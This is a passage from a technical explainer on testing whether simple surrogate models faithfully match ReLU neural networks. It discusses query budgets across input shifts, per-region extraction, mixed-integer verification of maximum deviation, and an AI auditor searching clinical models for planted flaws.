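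The flaws changed the predicted log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a bad outcome to the probability of a good one. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

| Planted flaw | Effect on the prediction | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | lowers the log-odds by 1 for 6–13% of patients | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | makes a known risk factor appear protective | 21 of 24 |
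| Implausible step | raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 above some age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and was not told which ones had flaws. It could run code that queried the model, but it had no access to the model's internals or any patient records. It also had to write a surrogate as a sum of simple terms. Across all 32 models, these surrogates explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds. A standard surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted to the training patients' records explained 95.9%.

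Liu and Yang scored the surrogates on real patients who had joined the trial later than those in the training data, whereas GPT-6 Astra had queried only inputs it made up. In this case, agreement extended well beyond the queried inputs. But the surrogates were long, with a median of 128 terms. They were least accurate for the neural networks, at 94.1%. These networks used tanh rather than ReLU, so they have no linear regions to count.

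In all three missed runs, the flaw was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) in a logistic regression that predicted death. The original effect was 0.29 in log-odds, the smallest of the eight that were reversed. A script Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind the prompt did not name. Every flaw affected at least 1% of patients, and all but one affected at least 6%. A flaw as rare as the fourth neuron's triangle would be much harder to find.

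GPT-6 Astra also reported many minor or false problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described something that was in the model but was small or affected only some patients. For 15% of the 1,089 reports, the program found no trace of the supposed problem. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in all but three of its 24 audits of clean models. However, 68 of the 69 runs that found the planted flaw listed it first, and any report can be checked with further queries.

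A surrogate's average score might not reveal such a flaw. Suppose a flaw lowers the log-odds by 1 for 7% of patients and the surrogate misses it completely. This adds at most 0.07 to the average absolute difference between the surrogate and the model, which was 0.126 across the study. But in a clinic that treats only this group, the surrogate's log-odds could be off by about 1 for every patient.

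### Dividing a query budget among shifts

A tester who expects the inputs to change can test the likely changes directly, in four steps:

1. List the sources of input that matter, including those that are rare now but may become common.
2. Draw a separate random sample from each source.
3. Choose the smallest disagreement rate p that the test must detect in each source, and make about 3/p queries there.
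4. Record how many test inputs fall in activation regions that contained no fitting input.

For the surrogate of B and a budget of 10,000 queries, the plan might look like this:

| Source | Smallest rate to detect | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scans | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| New scanner | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Letters from abroad | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Faint or smudged ink | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Children's handwriting | 0.5% | 600 |

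This takes 9,600 queries and leaves 400 for investigating any disagreements. The rates should depend on how many images each source will supply and how much harm an error would do.

A single sample of the ordinary mail would be much less informative about the rare sources. If 2% of the mail comes from abroad, only about 190 of 9,600 queries would use foreign letters. If the two models disagree on 0.2% of foreign letters, there is about a 68% chance of seeing no disagreement in those 190 queries. With 1,500 queries on foreign letters, that chance falls to 5%.

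Pooling can also hide poor agreement within groups. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence of two language models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, on yes-or-no questions. Across all the questions, one model's confidence accounted for 66% of the variation in the other's. When the questions were split by correct answer, it accounted for only 42% in one group and 35% in the other. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from both models distinguishing "yes" questions from "no" questions. The stand-in here is another language model rather than a simple surrogate, but pooled scores can mislead in the same way for both.

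Separate samples also make new mixtures easier to handle, because the disagreement rate of a mixture is the weighted average of its sources' rates. If all the queries in the table agree and all five limits hold, the rate is at most 0.5% for any mixture of these sources, with no need to estimate c. A new combination, such as smudged letters from abroad, needs its own sample because it may behave differently from both of its parts.

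Each limit has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%. To have 95% confidence in all five together, the tester can use 99% for each, which takes about 14,700 queries. Raising every rate in the table by half brings this back to about 9,800.

The samples should be real inputs where possible, because artificial ones may describe cases that cannot occur. Burger added random noise to records from a US census dataset and found that 73% of the altered records broke basic physical constraints, for example by having negative capital gains. Noise that preserved the correlations between the input variables did no better. A surrogate that agrees with the network on such records may still disagree with it on real people's records.

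### Inputs in unseen regions

The fourth step needs the network's weights but little storage. An activation pattern of B takes 192 bits, so the patterns of a million fitting inputs take 24 megabytes. For each source, the tester counts the test inputs whose pattern matches none of the stored ones.

For image classifiers, this count may be close to 100% for every source, because nearly every image has its own activation region. It is then more useful to record how many neurons differ between each test input's pattern and the nearest fitting pattern. A source whose inputs typically differ by 40 neurons is further from the fitting data than one whose inputs differ by five.

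It is not known whether either number predicts the surrogate's errors, so the count of unseen regions is best treated as an untested diagnostic. Ji and colleagues showed that networks make more mistakes on inputs with unusual patterns, but they measured the networks' errors rather than a surrogate's. The mismatch that Lim and colleagues measured is a related diagnostic that does not involve counting regions. In a small ReLU network, the mismatch and the explainer's error both grew as they made the shift stronger. In GPT-2, the mismatch was much larger on financial filings than on recent web text, yet substituting the transcoder changed the prediction loss less on the filings (0.020 against 0.028).

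The count can mislead in both directions. If the inputs to the network that returns x₁ shift towards x₁ = 1, the surrogate that always outputs 0 becomes badly wrong, even though no input falls in an unseen region. In the credit records, nearly every applicant fell in a separate region, yet a single logistic regression was usually enough.

A tester can check the diagnostic on the project's data by comparing disagreement rates for test inputs with nearby and distant patterns. If 40 of 2,000 distant inputs disagree and only 4 of 2,000 nearby ones do, distance helps predict disagreement for this surrogate, and the remaining queries should go to sources with many distant inputs. If the rates are about the same, the tester can ignore the distances. In either case, the upper limit for each source depends only on the number of queries and disagreements for that source.

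## Using the weights where queries run out

A tester who has the network's weights can compute which affine function the network applies at a given input and the exact boundary of the region where it applies, so a check at one point can cover the whole region. The tester can also use the weights to prove how the network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.

### One input settles its whole region

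Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call their method OpenBox. It takes one forward pass (the ordinary calculation of an output from an input) and turns it into a formula with exact boundaries:

1. Run the input through the network and note which neurons are on.
2. Replace the ReLU of every neuron that is on by its weighted sum, and the ReLU of every neuron that is off by zero. This leaves a chain of affine functions.
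3. Multiply out the chain to get a single affine function of the input.
4. Write each neuron's weighted sum as an affine function of the input too, and require it to keep its present sign.

The inequalities from step 4 describe the activation region exactly. Chu and colleagues count two inequalities per neuron because their method also covers activations with more than two linear pieces, but ReLU needs only one.

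As an example, keep the first layer of the small network from the beginning and add a second layer of two neurons:

- k₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂)
- k₂ = max(0, h₂ + h₃ − 1)

The new output is F = 2k₁ + k₂. At the input (0.5, 0.3), the weighted sums in the first layer are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, so h₁ = x, h₂ = y and h₃ = 0. The sums in the second layer are x − y = 0.2 and y − 1 = −0.7, so only k₁ is on. In this region the network therefore computes F = 2(x − y), and the five neurons give five inequalities:

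x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1, x − y > 0, y ≤ 1.

The first and last follow from the other three, so the region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, ½).

Suppose a decision tree returns 0.5 throughout this triangle. The network returns 0.4 at the queried input, so the two differ by 0.1 there. But the difference between two affine functions on a triangle is largest at a corner. The network returns 0, 2 and 0 at the three corners, so the tree is wrong by as much as 1.5.

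With hundreds of inputs, a region can have far too many corners to list, but a linear program finds the largest difference without listing them. If the region overlaps several leaves of the tree, the tester solves two programs for each leaf, one for each direction of error. Classifiers usually end with a nonlinear step that turns scores into probabilities. This step preserves the order of the scores, so the tester can work with the scores instead.

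### Small regions limit what this achieves

By the formula of Chu and colleagues, extracting one region's function from B takes about 6.9 million multiplications, the same as 120 ordinary queries. That is little computation, but B has too many activation regions to extract them all. A billion extractions cover at most one in 18 billion of them, the same share as a billion queries can visit. Nearly every digit image has a region to itself, so the next image will almost certainly fall outside the regions already extracted.

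The method works much better on networks with few neurons. Chu and colleagues trained two networks with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, one to tell ankle boots from bags and the other to tell coats from pullovers. The 8,000 training images fell into 78 regions of the first network and 23 of the second. Each network has more regions than that, because eight generic neurons in the first layer already divide the input space into 256. When they retrained the networks with non-negative and sparse weights, the counts dropped to 3 and 18, while test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer could therefore train a network to be easier for others to check.

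*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* has a similar example from home lending. A network with two layers of five neurons predicted defaults from 55 inputs about as well as the best earlier models, and the training cases reached only 62 regions. A tester could compare a surrogate with the full linear formula for each of those regions. In the larger network for FICO's credit records, 98.2% of the 7,423 regions reached contained a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome.

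A settled region stays settled when the inputs change, because its proof covers every input in the region, whatever the source. The sorting office's certificate from a random sample, by contrast, may no longer hold once the office buys a new scanner. The office could therefore store the patterns of all settled regions, use the surrogate when a new image has one of those patterns, and run the network otherwise, although with B it could hardly ever use the surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes similar hybrid models, which use a readable model in one part of the input space and a black box in the rest.

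### Listing every region in a slice

A tester can also fix most of the inputs and examine every region reachable by varying the rest. Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, did this for Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of a video stream. Pensieve has 25 inputs and hidden layers of 768 and 128 neurons. They held 23 inputs at their average values and varied the other two, the connection speed and the number of seconds of video already loaded.

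Their method uses a solver to find an activation pattern that occurs in the slice, excludes that pattern, and repeats until the solver proves that none remain, so the final list is complete. In this slice, Pensieve goes straight from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never selects 1,200, although that option is available. Queries alone could suggest this but not prove it. All the examples in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

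Slices of the three example networks are also manageable. B has about 18,000 regions in a typical plane, and C has at most 4.7 million. If three of A's ten inputs vary, the one-layer formula gives an estimate of about 1.2 million regions, and letting a fourth vary raises the estimate to 56 million. Slices are useful for questions such as how a lender's decision about one applicant depends on income and debt, but they cannot establish global fidelity, because a plane takes up none of the volume of a 784-dimensional space.

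### Asking for the largest difference

The tester can avoid listing regions by encoding the network and the surrogate in a single *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver then searches for the input where the two models differ most. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the largest difference the *maximum deviation* and the search domain the *certification set*. If the maximum deviation is within the tolerance, the surrogate has global fidelity on that domain.

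Take a network with one neuron, h = max(0, x + y − 1), on the unit square. Its surrogate is a tree with one split, which answers 0 if x is at most ½ and 0.3 otherwise. Let z be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, let a be 1 in the tree's right leaf and 0 in its left leaf, and let g be the tree's answer. The program is to maximise h − g subject to

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 (the domain)
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ x + y − 1, h ≤ z and h ≤ x + y − z (the neuron)
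- a/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 + a/2 and g = 0.3a (the tree)
- z and a are each 0 or 1.

If z is 1, the second and fourth conditions on the neuron make h equal to x + y − 1. If z is 0, the first and third conditions make h zero. The program works because the weighted sum lies between −1 and 1 on the square. For other domains and neurons, the tester must first find the corresponding limits and put them into the third and fourth conditions.

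With both switches fixed, an ordinary linear program remains. Its maximum is 0.5 in the left leaf and 0.7 in the right leaf, the latter at x = y = 1. A second program, which maximises g − h, gives at most 0.3, so the maximum deviation is 0.7. A hundred random queries have about a 61% chance of finding no difference above 0.6.

A full network needs one such set of conditions for every hidden neuron, with each layer's outputs feeding the next layer's sums. For trees, Vidal and Ferry describe an encoding, originally for explaining groups of trees, that needs one yes-or-no variable per level, so a tree of depth 6 adds only six. The program for the small network with the fourth neuron, which random queries easily miss, has only four neuron switches, and it finds the error of 10 in the corner however small the triangle is.

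Solvers first allow each switch to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on the difference. They then fix the switches one at a time and drop any branch whose upper limit is below the best difference found so far, which saves them from trying every combination. A solver that runs out of time still returns an upper limit, and if that is within the tolerance, the proof is complete.

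### How far exact checking reaches

The difficulty of the comparison depends on both models. Wei and colleagues compare two decision trees by checking only pairs of overlapping leaves, at most 4,096 pairs for two trees of depth 6. Vidal and Ferry note that deciding whether one tree matches an ensemble of trees everywhere is NP-hard. Checking a surrogate against a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers is also hard in the worst case, even if the surrogate always outputs zero.

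Worst cases don't rule out success on particular networks. According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have made the leading mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. But if every extra neuron doubles the work, a million-fold speed-up makes room for only 20 more neurons, and B has 192. Dethise and Canini say that their approach does not apply to image or language models. They also found that networks of similar complexity took very different amounts of time, so a tester can't reliably predict the time from a network's size.

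Shrinking the domain helps because fewer neurons can switch within it. A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the domain needs no yes-or-no variable. In a small enough ball around one image, even B may have only a few neurons that switch. Wei and colleagues point out that work on verifying neural networks usually examines a single network close to particular inputs, whereas the maximum deviation compares two models over a wide domain. They give exact methods for trees and additive models, and leave methods for neural networks to later work.

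Their experiments with simpler models show why a wider domain matters. Using American mortgage applications from 2018, they compared several models with a reference tree of eight leaves, first on the test applications alone and then on every application within a given distance of a test application. For the logistic regression and an additive model, the maximum deviation was larger in the wider domain, so the test set had missed the largest deviation. For a single tree and a random forest, the maximum stayed the same.

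The location of the largest difference can be as useful as its size. The additive model's estimate exceeded the tree's most for applicants who had requested pre-approval and had debts above 52% of income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, while the additive model weighted the pre-approval request heavily. A tester checking a surrogate could add such cases to the fitting data and run the program again.

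A wide domain can also contain inputs that would never occur in practice. The cube of all images with valid pixel values consists almost entirely of noise, and the largest difference between B and a surrogate may well occur on a noise image. A tester who cares only about digits can use balls around real images instead, but the proof then covers only those balls.

### Grouping regions that behave alike

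If many regions have nearly the same affine function, checking one of them might be enough. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose that groups of nearby regions are a natural unit for describing what a network has learned. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as an activation region. The paper studies regions in the space of a hidden layer's values rather than the space of inputs.

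Black and colleagues argue that two neighbouring regions should have similar affine functions, because they differ in the state of only one neuron, unless that neuron's weights are unusually large. Inputs that the network transforms in similar ways probably also have similar meanings within the network, so a small enough group of regions should have a single meaning. They derived three predictions from this argument and tested them on InceptionV1, an image classifier, with some further tests on the language model GPT2-small.

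They collected hidden-layer values and grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm. Most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Grouping by on/off patterns alone also worked, with one group containing "http" and "https" and another containing terms for groups of patients in medical trials. However, they judged the groups by looking at examples, which does not show how much the affine functions vary within a group.

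Next, they counted how many neurons switched between two images and divided by the distance between the images' hidden-layer values. In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output.

The third prediction was only partly right. Black and colleagues expected that when they scaled a hidden layer's values up or down, the predicted class would change where boundaries were dense. They found many boundaries as they scaled the values down towards zero. But when they scaled the values up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries.

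They also found directions in the hidden layers that kept the same meaning across many regions, which suggests that a description without regions may sometimes be enough. They say they are unsure whether the benefits of their approach outweigh its drawbacks. More recently, Göring and colleagues classified images by a vote among training images with similar patterns, and their results support the link between patterns and classes.

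The merging procedure in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* left about four groups for the house prices, and the average test error rose only from 0.0074 to 0.0079. For the artificial wave, it left about ten groups, and the error rose by almost half, from 0.049 to 0.072.

### What a group would have to prove

A few groups can stand for all regions only if they cover the whole domain and each group has one formula that matches the network within the tolerance everywhere in that group. Clustering can't show this because it only uses regions that contain a tested input.

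Similar activation patterns don't guarantee similar functions either. When the fourth neuron in the small network switches on, the pattern changes in only one place, but the slope in each input jumps from 0 to 10,000. Black and colleagues set aside this case of unusually large weights. Small changes can also add up. In the networks that Gaines and Bi measured, about 75 steps were enough to get from any region to any other, so a chain of similar neighbours can connect regions with very different functions.

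For a network with one hidden layer and one output, a tester can prove that a group is sound without listing its regions. Let neuron i have weight vector wᵢ, weighted sum tᵢ and output weight vᵢ. Take the affine function of the region around an input c and extend it beyond that region. At another input x, the network's output minus this extended function is exactly

the sum of vᵢ × |tᵢ(x)| over the neurons that are in a different state at x than at c.

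If x is within distance r of c, then |tᵢ(x)| for such a neuron is at most r‖wᵢ‖ − |tᵢ(c)|. The error anywhere in the ball is therefore at most the sum of

|vᵢ| × (r‖wᵢ‖ − |tᵢ(c)|)

over the neurons for which the bracket is positive.

In the original three-neuron network, take the disc with centre c = (0.5, 0.3) and radius r = 0.25. Only the third neuron can switch inside it. That neuron's weight vector has length √2, its weighted sum at c is −0.2 and its output weight is −1, so the formula x + y is within 0.25 × √2 − 0.2, or about 0.154, of the network everywhere in the disc. This bound covers part of a second region as well as part of the one containing c. If the disc also reached the fourth neuron's triangle, the weight of 10,000 would make the bound much larger, and the tester would know not to group those regions.

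The bound adds up every neuron's worst case, so it becomes loose when many neurons can switch. In deeper networks, a switch in one layer also changes the weighted sums in later layers. The tester can get the exact error by running the mixed-integer program with the group's formula as the surrogate and the group's part of the input space as the domain. The tester can therefore use clustering to propose groups and then prove them with the program, although the program may be too slow for a large group.

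### Cost and strength of the three methods

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost for B | What agreement proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | outputs | 1.2 × 10⁵ operations per query | with 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is below 3/N for that source of inputs |
| Per-region extraction | weights | 1.4 × 10⁷ operations per region, plus the linear programs | the models agree on every input in the extracted regions |
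| Exact verification | weights and a stated domain | impossible to predict reliably, and probably out of reach for the whole cube | the models agree on every input in the domain |

Random queries are the best way to measure average agreement on ordinary mail, even for someone who has B's weights, because a million extracted regions would contain almost none of the next day's images. The weights are more useful for specific questions, such as whether the surrogate can go wrong within a small distance of a particular image, or anywhere on the straight line between two images. Checking such a line probably involves only a few hundred of B's regions.
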